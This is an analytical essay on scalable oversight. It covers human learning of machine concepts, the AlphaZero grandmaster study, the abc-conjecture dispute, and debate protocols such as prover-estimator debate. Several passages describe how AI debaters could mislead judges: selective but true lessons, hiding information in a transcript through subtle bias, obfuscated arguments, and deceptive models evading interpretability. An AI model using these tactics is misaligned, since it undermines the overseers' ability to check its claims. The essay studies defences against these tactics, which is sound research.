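The SmartVault's reporter only answers questions, while a derivation gives the reviewer steps to check, which is an advantage if those steps are the AI's actual reasons. Christiano and colleagues worried that as language models become harder to understand, it will become less clear whether they use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a person would say. A human simulator, which does the latter, could write a whole derivation without unfamiliar words, so plain language is not evidence of an honest translation.

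Seeing all the steps may not be enough either. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that shares its laser measurements with a human operator. Both have the same data, but only the drone can identify the shapes the measurements represent. The engineer who reads the three-line dorvic argument is in much the same position as the operator.

The assumption that an AI might discard all familiar concepts seems too pessimistic for current language models. They learn from human writing, and the odd words that people have decoded in their reasoning had plain equivalents. A derivation is more likely to use mostly ordinary concepts, with one or two unfamiliar terms. The reviewer can then use the ordinary concepts to ask about the unfamiliar terms, such as whether every dorvic blade has small pores.

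The SmartVault example is too optimistic in another respect. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that people label the training scenarios correctly, but reviewers often approve flawed derivations. If reviewers tend to miss the same types of error, such as a familiar word used in a new sense, training on their verdicts could teach an AI to exploit those errors.

The danger also depends on how developers use the verdicts. The SmartVault system is risky because it searches for actions that look good on video. A developer runs a similar search by generating 1,000 derivations and keeping the one reviewers find most convincing, or by training a model to win approval. An AI that writes a single derivation and hasn't been trained to persuade reviewers is less likely to mislead them.

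The limit on resources matters least when a reviewer has one important decision to make. Christiano and colleagues need a method that uses few enough resources to cover everything a system has learned. An airline deciding whether to keep a fleet in service could have engineers study dorvic blades for months. Gradient descent may have produced thousands of concepts that nobody has time to learn, but these engineers would need to learn only one.

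## What it takes to learn a concept from a machine

Suppose the airline gives an engineer three months to study dorvic blades, and she then reports that she knows what "dorvic" means. Before the airline relies on her review of blade 638, it needs a way to check whether she is right.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It counts as knowledge because it helps with some task, and as a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for example, can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. If that is what a concept is, you can test a learner by setting tasks, without asking whether they feel they understand. Four tasks matter to a reviewer:

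- Sorting new cases: the engineer looks at scans she has never seen and says which blades are dorvic.
- Predicting consequences: she says whether a dorvic blade would still be dorvic after a repair, and how the repair would affect its life.
- Spotting misuse: a colleague slips a bad step into a derivation, such as applying a result about dorvic blades to one that isn't dorvic, and she objects.
- Explaining: she teaches a second engineer, who then sorts new blades without her help.

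People can do some of these and not others. A chess player may find the right move and be unable to say why, so a poor explanation is only weak evidence that someone lacks the concept. Spotting misuse is probably the most important of the four for reviewing a derivation. An engineer could sort scans very well by eye and still accept a step that treats being dorvic as permanent when a repair can change it.

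Reciting a definition is much easier than any of these tasks. The engineer could memorise "a blade is dorvic if the network's score is above 0.5" in a few seconds. Language models can also define a concept correctly but fail to produce an example of it. Feeling that you understand a concept is also an unreliable sign that you do, as the example below of one of the world's best chess players shows.

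### What 17 out of 20 shows

Suppose the airline tests the engineer on 20 new scans. For each one, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a dorvic or a non-dorvic blade, so the engineer can't do well by always giving the same answer. She gets 17 right.

If she were guessing, each answer would have an even chance of being right. There are 1,140 ways to get exactly 17 right, 190 ways to get 18, 20 ways to get 19 and one way to get all 20, which makes 1,351 of the 2^20 possible results. Her chance of getting at least 17 right would be about 0.0013, so she almost certainly wasn't guessing.

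But she may have learned something other than "dorvic". Suppose most dorvic blades have small pores, and she has been sorting the blades by pore size. If that rule agrees with the true concept on 85% of cases, she will get 17 out of 20 on average by using it. She will get 17 or more about 65% of the time and a perfect score about 4% of the time. So her result is what you would expect from someone who had learned "small pores".

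A longer test of the same kind helps, but slowly. If her rule agreed with the concept on 99% of cases, the airline would need 299 random scans to have a 95% chance of including even one on which they differ. Choosing the cases works much better. A tester who suspects that her rule relies on pore size can pick ten dorvic blades with large pores and ten non-dorvic blades with small ones, and the pore rule will get all 20 wrong.

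The tester has to think of the stand-in first, which is hard when nobody else knows the concept either. Asking the engineer how she decides may reveal it. The tester can also train several engineers separately and look at the blades where they disagree, since at least one engineer must be wrong about each. But if they all picked up the same stand-in, they will agree and nobody will notice.

A rule that works on 85% of the fleet may fail on blades with unusual histories, which are the ones the airline most wants the system's help with. The test also scores the engineer against the system's own labels, so a perfect score would show only that she uses "dorvic" as the system does. She would still need separate evidence that dorvic blades last.

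### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that its neural network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

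AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining the network with a search through possible continuations. In each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that the search had considered. They then looked for a *concept vector*, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit in a layer of the network. Let *z*⁺ be the units' activity at some point in the preferred continuation, and *z*⁻ their activity at the same point in a worse one. The concept vector *v* has to satisfy

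*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every point along the way. The dot means that you multiply matching entries and add up the results, which gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present. For a concept that the preferred plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. The method favours vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out anything irrelevant.

This produced many vectors, including some for ideas that people already knew and some that applied to only one position. To find the more advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

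The first test was whether another program could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. In the reported examples, it improved significantly more than a pupil that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage of the selection removed 97.6% of the concepts.

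The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

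*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though their results are anonymous. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best continuations beside them, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. An answer was right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

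| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 1 |

(The journal version prints the last score as 7 of 15, but only 7 of 16 fits the percentages and the average gain that it reports.)

The players' total score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Given the total gain of 11 puzzles and the mix of improvements and declines, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported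 standard error suggests.

### What the players learned

One of the concepts involves quiet moves that prepare a surprising sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards.

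The researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Strong players know the individual ideas, but AlphaZero combines them in surprising ways. So the grandmaster may have learned a concept that neither they nor the researchers can define, which is roughly what you would expect from learning by example.

Another concept involves gaining space on the board while behind in material. Before studying it, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle but missed some of the follow-up. After reading the program's analysis, the player described the plan accurately and added that it "seems convincing to me". In a later puzzle for the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn the concept. One puzzle is thin evidence, but it shows that an expert can find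 a plan convincing and still not apply the same concept later.

The scores could also be too low. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. They may have recognised the idea without trusting it enough to play it.

A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. The test on programs had one, since some pupil programs trained on random positions. No grandmaster studied random positions, so nobody knows how much the players would have gained from studying any 12 of AlphaZero's surprising moves. They may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players already routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That's plausible, but a few more players and a set of random puzzles would have been more convincing. The players also got different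 puzzles before and after studying, and with only four per concept in each round, one or two easy ones could produce an apparent gain.

The study covers only part of what a reviewer needs. The players had to choose moves, and a substitute for the concept, such as "look for a quiet move on the other side of the board", might work quite often for that. They were not told which puzzles belonged to which concept, or asked to sort positions, find a misused concept or teach another player.

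The researchers could also choose which concepts to teach, and from a large pool they kept those that another program could learn from examples. A reviewer can't choose, because the derivation about blade 638 depends on "dorvic" whether or not anyone can teach it. The study is evidence that the very best human experts can learn some machine concepts. It is much weaker evidence about whether an ordinary engineer could learn a particular one.

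Mathematicians now face a similar problem with much more at stake. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. Although Alpöge had directed the work, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

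It is too early to say how much of the proof requires new concepts. An earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that it combined things people had toyed with but never put together. AlphaZero's chess seems similar in this respect. If most machine discoveries combine familiar ideas, experts may be able to learn them fairly quickly, because they already know the ideas being combined.

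### Teaching by dialogue

The grandmasters had to learn from fixed examples and couldn't ask AlphaZero how it would respond to a different move. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future learners ask such questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that a language model teach its own concepts in conversation. Like a good tutor, the model would keep track of what the learner knows, notice confusion and offer explanations without being asked. Been Kim worked on both papers.

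They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with guidance. In their imagined example, a chess-playing language model finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" in small steps, designs puzzles for this player and answers questions.

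This could help with the stand-in problem. If the blade system detected that the engineer was relying on pore size, it could show her a dorvic blade with large pores and ask her to explain it. A fixed set of examples might take weeks to expose the same mistake. The airline should set aside the scans for her final test before the lessons begin. Otherwise, the system could choose both her practice scans and her test scans, and it might choose badly because it has a stake in her verdict.

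Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on a cooperative model. A conversation with a deceptive model may never touch on the behaviour it is hiding, so they recommend examining the model's internals for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by having researchers alter parts of the network while the model explains what is changing. A lying model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control. This is still only an idea, and it would be hard to apply when researchers don't understand the concept well enough to know which parts to alter.

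This is a serious limitation for oversight. An engineer learning about blades out of curiosity can reasonably assume that the system is trying to help, but a reviewer is often there because nobody is sure that it is.

It would also be hard to measure whether the teaching works, because the learner's replies shape the lesson and two people may have very different conversations about the same concept. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners for some of the testing, while still checking whether people get better at a real task. They also want the model to write a summary at the end of a conversation, so that other people can examine what it taught.

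### Giving a machine's concept a name

A related method, which Kim and colleagues call *neologism learning*, adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The word typically differs slightly in meaning from the nearest human word. For instance, "machine good" could stand for the model's own concept of a good answer. People can then use the word in questions and instructions to the model without first defining it in ordinary language.

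The new word has an advantage over the odd vocabulary in models' reasoning, because the researchers introduced it on purpose and know what they were trying to capture. "Machine good" is also less misleading than "good", since it shows the reader that the two may differ. But a name doesn't give anyone the concept. The engineer already has the word "dorvic" and still doesn't know which blades it applies to.

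A name could at least make the concept easier to test. Suppose the model explains "machine good" in plain English. Researchers could give this explanation to people who have never seen the term and ask them to choose between pairs of new answers. If their choices match the model's, the explanation has probably conveyed at least part of the concept. The researchers should include pairs in which a simpler rule, such as "longer answers are better", would lead to a different choice from the model's.

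### When critics and authors disagree about who has understood

All these tests need somebody who can mark the answers. Marking becomes difficult when a critic says a derivation is wrong and its author replies that the critic hasn't learned the concepts it uses. In a well-known case from mathematics, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the *abc conjecture* in 2012, using his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

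The conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that share no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than *c*. The conjecture implies that *c* can never be very much larger than the product. More exactly, for any fixed power above 1, *c* is always less than some constant times the product raised to that power.

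Mochizuki's papers introduce many terms, including "Hodge theaters", "Frobenioids" and "log-links". For years, hardly anyone could say whether the proof worked. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) quotes the mathematician Brian Conrad, who observed that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for it. Frank Calegari noted that other mathematicians were reluctant to call it wrong because they couldn't point to a definite error. These readers were experts in number theory, but most were in much the same position as the engineer with the three-line argument.

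In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that "there is no proof", and in *Why abc is still a conjecture* they locate the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

A simplified version of their objection needs only two quantities. Let *Q* be the quantity that the proof has to bound, and let *D* be a quantity that may appear in the bound. The argument averages over whole numbers *j* from 1 up to some limit. Leaving out error terms, Mochizuki's version says:

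−*Q* ≤ (average of *j*) × *D* − (average of *j*²) × *Q*

If *j* takes only the values 1 and 2, the averages of *j* and *j*² are 1.5 and 2.5. The inequality becomes −*Q* ≤ 1.5*D* − 2.5*Q*, which simplifies to *Q* ≤ *D*, the kind of bound the proof needs. Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports a version without the factor *j*², which gives −*Q* ≤ 1.5*D* − *Q*. The *Q* terms cancel and leave 0 ≤ 1.5*D*, which was already known because *D* is never negative.

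To reach this conclusion, they treated several copies that Mochizuki's theory keeps separate as a single object. They acknowledge that some of their simplifications are drastic, but say Mochizuki could not convince them that the simplifications were illegitimate. They also say they are certain the problem would remain if they restored every subtlety.

Mochizuki (2019), in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15–20, 2018*, replies that this simplification is the mistake. He gives a rough model of his argument with two positive numbers, *A* and *B*, where *A* = 2*B* by definition. A theorem shows that −2*B* ≤ −2*A* + 1. Substituting *A* for 2*B* gives −*A* ≤ −2*A* + 1, so *A* is at most 1. In his view, Scholze and Stix have in effect assumed that *A* = *B*. Combined with *A* = 2*B*, this makes both numbers zero, although they are supposed to be positive. He says the contradiction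 shows only that *A* and *B* are different.

Mochizuki is right that you can break a valid argument by merging things it keeps apart. In effect, he accuses his critics of equivocating by using one label for several objects. But his model assumes the inequality −2*B* ≤ −2*A* + 1, and the dispute is about whether his theory provides such an inequality. Keeping every label in place, as in the test with calm₁, calm₂ and calm₃, shows only that someone still has to prove how the labelled versions relate.

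Mochizuki and his critics, Scholze and Stix, also disagree about whether the critics understood his theory. Mochizuki writes that a week is never enough and that real progress typically takes months. Scholze and Stix write that he agreed in Kyoto that they had a good understanding of the substantial mathematical content. Either side could be right. The danger is that accepting the proof becomes part of what it means to understand it, because then no critic can count as having understood it.

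One remedy would be to agree on a test that doesn't depend on the disputed step. Mochizuki could write 20 statements about Hodge theaters, half of them false, and ask his critics to find the false ones. His supporters should take a test too, because someone who can't tell a damaged version of the argument for Corollary 3.12 from the original can't credibly vouch for the original. The critics could alter the argument in several places and ask the supporters which versions fail and why.

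A reviewer who counted only supporters and opponents of Mochizuki's proof would miss positions like that of Joshi (2025), whose *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* says that both sides are partly wrong. Joshi thinks the proof is incomplete because it needs many different versions of a certain structure and never clearly proves that they exist. He says that Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly argued that the versions cannot exist. He also says that his own work defines the structure precisely and exhibits many examples.

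### Where the formal version stands

Both Mochizuki and independent mathematicians are now trying to formalize the argument in the proof checker Lean. The independent effort, Project LANA at Japan's ZEN University, started at full scale in September 2024. In July 2026, it reported that many of its members still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that the original papers do not make clear why two calculations of the same kind of quantity are "tautologically equivalent". A reader would need this type of link to keep the labels and still reach the conclusion.

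Nearly two years after the project started at full scale, its members still haven't decided whether this is a real gap or whether they don't yet understand the theory deeply enough.

Mochizuki sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he says that the logic of his theory is fairly simple and that a formal version would protect it from misreading. He divides the work into five stages, the first of which is the disputed step. In April 2026, his group had only what he calls "skeletal" code for the final part of that stage, and he said the code needed more time before public release. In August 2026, Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reported that most of the field still regarded the abc conjecture as open and Mochizuki's theory as flawed.

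Writing Lean code is no longer the slow part of formalising a proof. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reported that Claude had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, in 13 million lines of code. But mathematicians had accepted and studied that proof for decades, so they largely agreed on what its steps meant. Before anyone can formalise the argument for Corollary 3.12, somebody has to write down a version that both Mochizuki and his critics recognise as his.

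## Teaching the judge during a debate or other review procedure

AlphaZero was not rewarded for winning the approval of the grandmasters who studied its puzzles, but a judge in a debate can't count on such a neutral teacher. If a derivation depends on the word "dorvic", the AI system that knows the word best is usually the one that wrote the derivation. That system can choose a lesson that contains nothing false but still leads the judge to accept its conclusion.

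### A true but selective lesson

Suppose two AI debaters disagree about blade 638. Alice says it is dorvic, and Bob says it isn't. The judge asks Alice what the word means. She shows the judge eight blades from the fleet's records. The four dorvic ones all have small pores, and the other four all have large pores. "So it depends on pore size?" the judge asks. "Pore size is a good guide," Alice replies. The judge sees that blade 638 has small pores and rules in her favour.

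Everything Alice said is true. She labelled all eight blades correctly, and pore size gives the right answer for 85% of the fleet. But she left out the exceptions, including blade 638. Bob could also use correct labels to teach the opposite rule, by showing four dorvic blades with large pores and four non-dorvic blades with small ones.

The judge can't detect the selection by looking at Alice's eight blades. Even if a computer had picked eight at random, there would have been a 27% chance that all of them fitted the pore-size rule. So the judge should ask for more, randomly chosen examples. These would probably show that exceptions exist, but not what makes a blade an exception.

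Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a similar freedom. A debater can often win in several ways, and can choose between them for reasons unrelated to the question. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but may also form a belief about the cause that nobody has examined.

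Their proof covers a narrower case than framing. In the debate they analyse, one debater reports the probability of each next step in a long computation, and the other can object if a report is too far off. The first debater can nudge every report slightly up if some hidden hypothesis is true, and slightly down if it is false. These nudges barely affect who wins, but together they put information about the hypothesis into the transcript. According to their formula, a nudge a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many reports to convey the same amount of information. The proof shows that a winning argument can carry a hidden message, but not that it would change readers' minds.

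To fix this, Holland and colleagues let the opponent also object to the average of recent reports. Averaging 100 reports can reveal a steady bias one-tenth the size of the smallest bias that a single report would reveal. Under this rule, when the claim is true, an unbiased debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a detectable bias wins less than 1% of the time. The examples in a lesson similarly need to be checked together, because each of Alice's eight blades would pass inspection by itself.

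### Letting the opponent correct the lesson

The simplest safeguard is to let Bob teach too. He can show the judge non-dorvic blades with small pores, so Alice gains little by leaving them out.

Some older debate rules would make this easier. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, and the rules added when debaters exploited ambiguity or misleading implications. One rule lets a debater dispute whether the opponent's statements support the answer, even if every statement is true. Bob could use it to attack Alice's selection without calling any of her labels false.

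Another rule, *cross-examination*, stops a debater from changing what a word means during the debate. Suppose Alice says early on that dorvic blades have "small" pores. Later, when someone measures a 0.15-millimetre pore in blade 638, she says that "small" meant anything under 0.2. Bob can ask a copy of Alice, saved when she made the statement, what "small" meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate later examined, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says 0.1, Bob can quote that answer to the judge. Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggested questioning a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement.

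Cross-examination catches inconsistency, so it can miss a debater who is consistently wrong. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, they may both make the same mistake. If they disagree about whether an example is dorvic, the judge needs another way to settle it, such as labels recorded before the dispute began.

Bob also needs a reason to object. Lechner and colleagues analyse how debaters learn from a judge's verdicts. Their judge follows a fixed rule and learns nothing, so the theory doesn't establish any limit on what a judge could learn. It shows, however, how training can make an opponent useless. If developers train the opponent only to minimise its losses in the worst case, every strategy counts as optimal, because in the worst case the other debater always has an unbeatable argument. The opponent may then never challenge anything. In one example, this leaves at least a quarter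 of the answers wrong on average, however long training continues. If developers instead penalise the opponent only for losing debates it could have won, the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

### Using a separate teacher

The conflict of interest would be smaller if the teacher had no stake in the verdict. Developers could train a third AI system to teach the concept and reward it according to how well the judge then classifies blades that weren't in the lesson. A judge who learned only the pore-size rule would classify about 85% of random blades correctly, so the teacher could earn a higher reward by explaining the exceptions.

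A judge can have a high average score and still fail on an important kind of case. Suppose the judge goes wrong only on repaired blades, and one blade in 200 has been repaired. The judge scores 99.5%, but it will still be wrong about blade 638 if that blade has been repaired. If the testers sorted the fleet into 20 kinds of blade and gave each kind equal weight, the score would fall to 95%, and a breakdown by kind would show that the errors were on repaired blades. This works only if someone has already thought to treat repaired blades as a separate kind.

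As with the engineer's test, the labels may have to come from the system under review. Collecting them before the dispute stops the system from relabelling blades to win, but doesn't correct the system's consistent mistakes. A teacher that is a copy of Alice may not be neutral either, even if nobody rewards it for her success.

Another theoretical example from Lechner and colleagues hints that helping and opposing should sometimes be separate jobs. The first debater has two possible arguments for each correct answer, and the judge reliably accepts only one of them. If the first debater picks the other argument, the opponent can make the judge reject the correct answer. Opposed debaters can get half of the answers wrong in the worst case, even with the better reward described above. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because the second debater doesn't exploit a bad choice of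 argument. The example is artificial, but a judge who has only just met a concept may also reject a correct claim because of how someone argues for it.

### Fixing the lesson before the question

Alice could choose misleading examples because she knew the dispute was about blade 638. If the teacher has to finish the lesson before learning which blade is in dispute, it can't pick examples to suit that blade.

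However, a system that has already reached a conclusion about a blade could slant its lesson to support that conclusion. Reviewers could take the lesson from a copy of the system saved before it examined blade 638, but that copy couldn't teach "dorvic" if the system coined the term while studying that blade. Instead, they could ask for derivations about 50 blades and a single lesson to cover them all, then choose one derivation at random to examine. It would then be harder for the system to slant the lesson towards one blade without making it worse for the others.

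If the system benefits whenever a judge calls a blade dorvic, it can still teach too broad a version of the concept, which would help it whichever blade comes up. A test on unseen blades would help catch this, which is a good reason to combine the two designs.

A fixed lesson also can't answer questions that nobody foresaw. The judge may ask about a coating that the lesson never mentioned, and by then the teacher may know which answer would help one side. In Barnes and Christiano's experiments, debaters could ask a "question-definer" what the original physics problem meant. The question-definer saw these questions but not the debate. A similar role might work for "dorvic", although the question-definer was explaining ordinary language and needed no more expertise than the judge.

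### Teaching every helper

In amplification, every helper who has to decide whether a blade is dorvic has to learn the concept. In Ought's thought experiment, everyone has 15 minutes and 100 helpers, so two levels contain 10,100 helpers. If each needs a ten-minute lesson, the lessons take about 1,700 hours in total, and each helper has five minutes left for the question. The scheme can't handle a concept that takes more than 15 minutes to learn.

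Developers could teach the concept once instead. In the version of amplification that Beth Barnes describes on the podcast AXRP (2021), the first model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. If the person learned "dorvic" before providing the examples, the model could imitate someone who already knew it. But developers would need new examples and more training whenever another new term appeared in a derivation.

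Helpers taught separately can also misunderstand the lesson independently of one another. If each of 100 helpers has a 5% chance of learning the pore-size rule by mistake, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one does. The person who combines their answers then sees "dorvic" used in two senses, with no sign of the difference. Giving identical copies the same lesson makes this less likely, but then they may all make the same mistake.

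The person can reduce the teaching needed by keeping the word out of most subquestions. If the task is to count the dorvic blades in a fleet, only the helpers who classify blades need the concept, because the others just add up numbers.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Sometimes a concept takes too long to teach, and the honest debater has to argue without it. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts' concepts make their arguments compact, and that experts may trust those concepts from experience rather than because of any explicit argument. A version of the argument that a layperson can follow may be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that this version can be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

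A long argument gives a dishonest debater more places to hide an error. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both debaters know that an argument contains an error, but neither can find it. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true." Exactly one of these must be false, but Bob can't tell which. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million claims and only one is false. A debate follows a single branch, so if Bob guesses at each split, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the error.

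Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments can look similar because they can also be long and depend on many steps. Two honest arguments they had only partly written out already contained about 30 claims each. On the claims a judge would decide directly, the debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

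Amplification has the same weakness. In a reply below the article, the team explained that a person may split a question into subquestions that no helper can answer. The resulting tree of questions can look just like a good one unless somebody checks all of it.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the final round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it is wrong in the other direction.

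Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 0.1 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also make each estimate depend on the answers before it, so he can say that the tenth subclaim is certainly false if the first nine are true, which fits his view that the overall claim is false.

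*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest Bob can do this for complicated arguments too, with computing power comparable to Alice's. The guarantee holds on average over many questions. Alice has to keep the number of subclaims small, because the bound on Bob's work roughly quadruples with each one she adds.

The protocol makes an honest Alice's task harder, because Bob can defeat a delicate argument by doubting each part of it a little. She needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each subclaim might be 95% sure of the conclusion, because several subclaims support it separately. In a comment on the summary, Barnes notes that this requirement excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct. She also says that the protocol doesn't solve the examples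 in the 2020 article.

Li and colleagues later strengthened the guarantee with a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, for every question rather than only on average. But the debate may need many repetitions. For example, if Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, his chance of following the error through five rounds is about one in 1,000. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the judge only as a source of answers.

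### When the judge cannot interpret the final claim

Neither protocol helps a judge who has to rule on "blade 638 is dorvic" without knowing what "dorvic" means. If the judge decides by pore size, Alice and Bob will learn to predict what such a judge would say. Like the SmartVault's human simulator, they would report the judge's beliefs rather than their own.

One of Brown-Cohen and Irving's readers raised a similar worry, asking what would happen if judges consistently found negative-sounding claims improbable. Irving replied that a systematic bias can make the result unsafe even if you follow every branch of the argument. He thinks protocols may be able to withstand some kinds of systematic error, but calls such error a big issue that needs more work.

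Stability gives some protection. If the case for blade 638 rests on 30 pieces of evidence and only three involve the word "dorvic", the judge might still reach the right verdict after getting all three wrong. But if all 30 involve it, one misunderstanding can affect every answer. The theory shows how to build stable arguments from independent evidence, but the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell. This would be especially hard for a judge who doesn't understand "dorvic", because three apparently separate signs of a dorvic blade might all depend on its pores.

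Barnes hopes a future protocol could detect when the debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument. That would let judges trust some long, delicate arguments. But she adds that models may still contain knowledge they can't support with an argument people can understand.

There is little evidence yet about how well prover-estimator debate works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions and report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the models learn in training, and argue that the models' size isn't the only problem. However, both debaters started from a model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability when tested without training. The result is therefore weak evidence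 about what much larger models would learn.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Ordinary debate has done better with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Some participants chose between two statements, saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about them, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants instead had a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

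| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. People who heard only one side, from a single adviser, became no more accurate, which fits the concern about teachers who have a stake in the answer. But the debate judges still got 42% of the questions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

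The test with a different question is the closest measure of whether judges learned something they could reuse. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. The evidence is too weak to establish that the benefit transferred, although Carro and colleagues say it appeared to. Accuracy on the new question could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%, a range that includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

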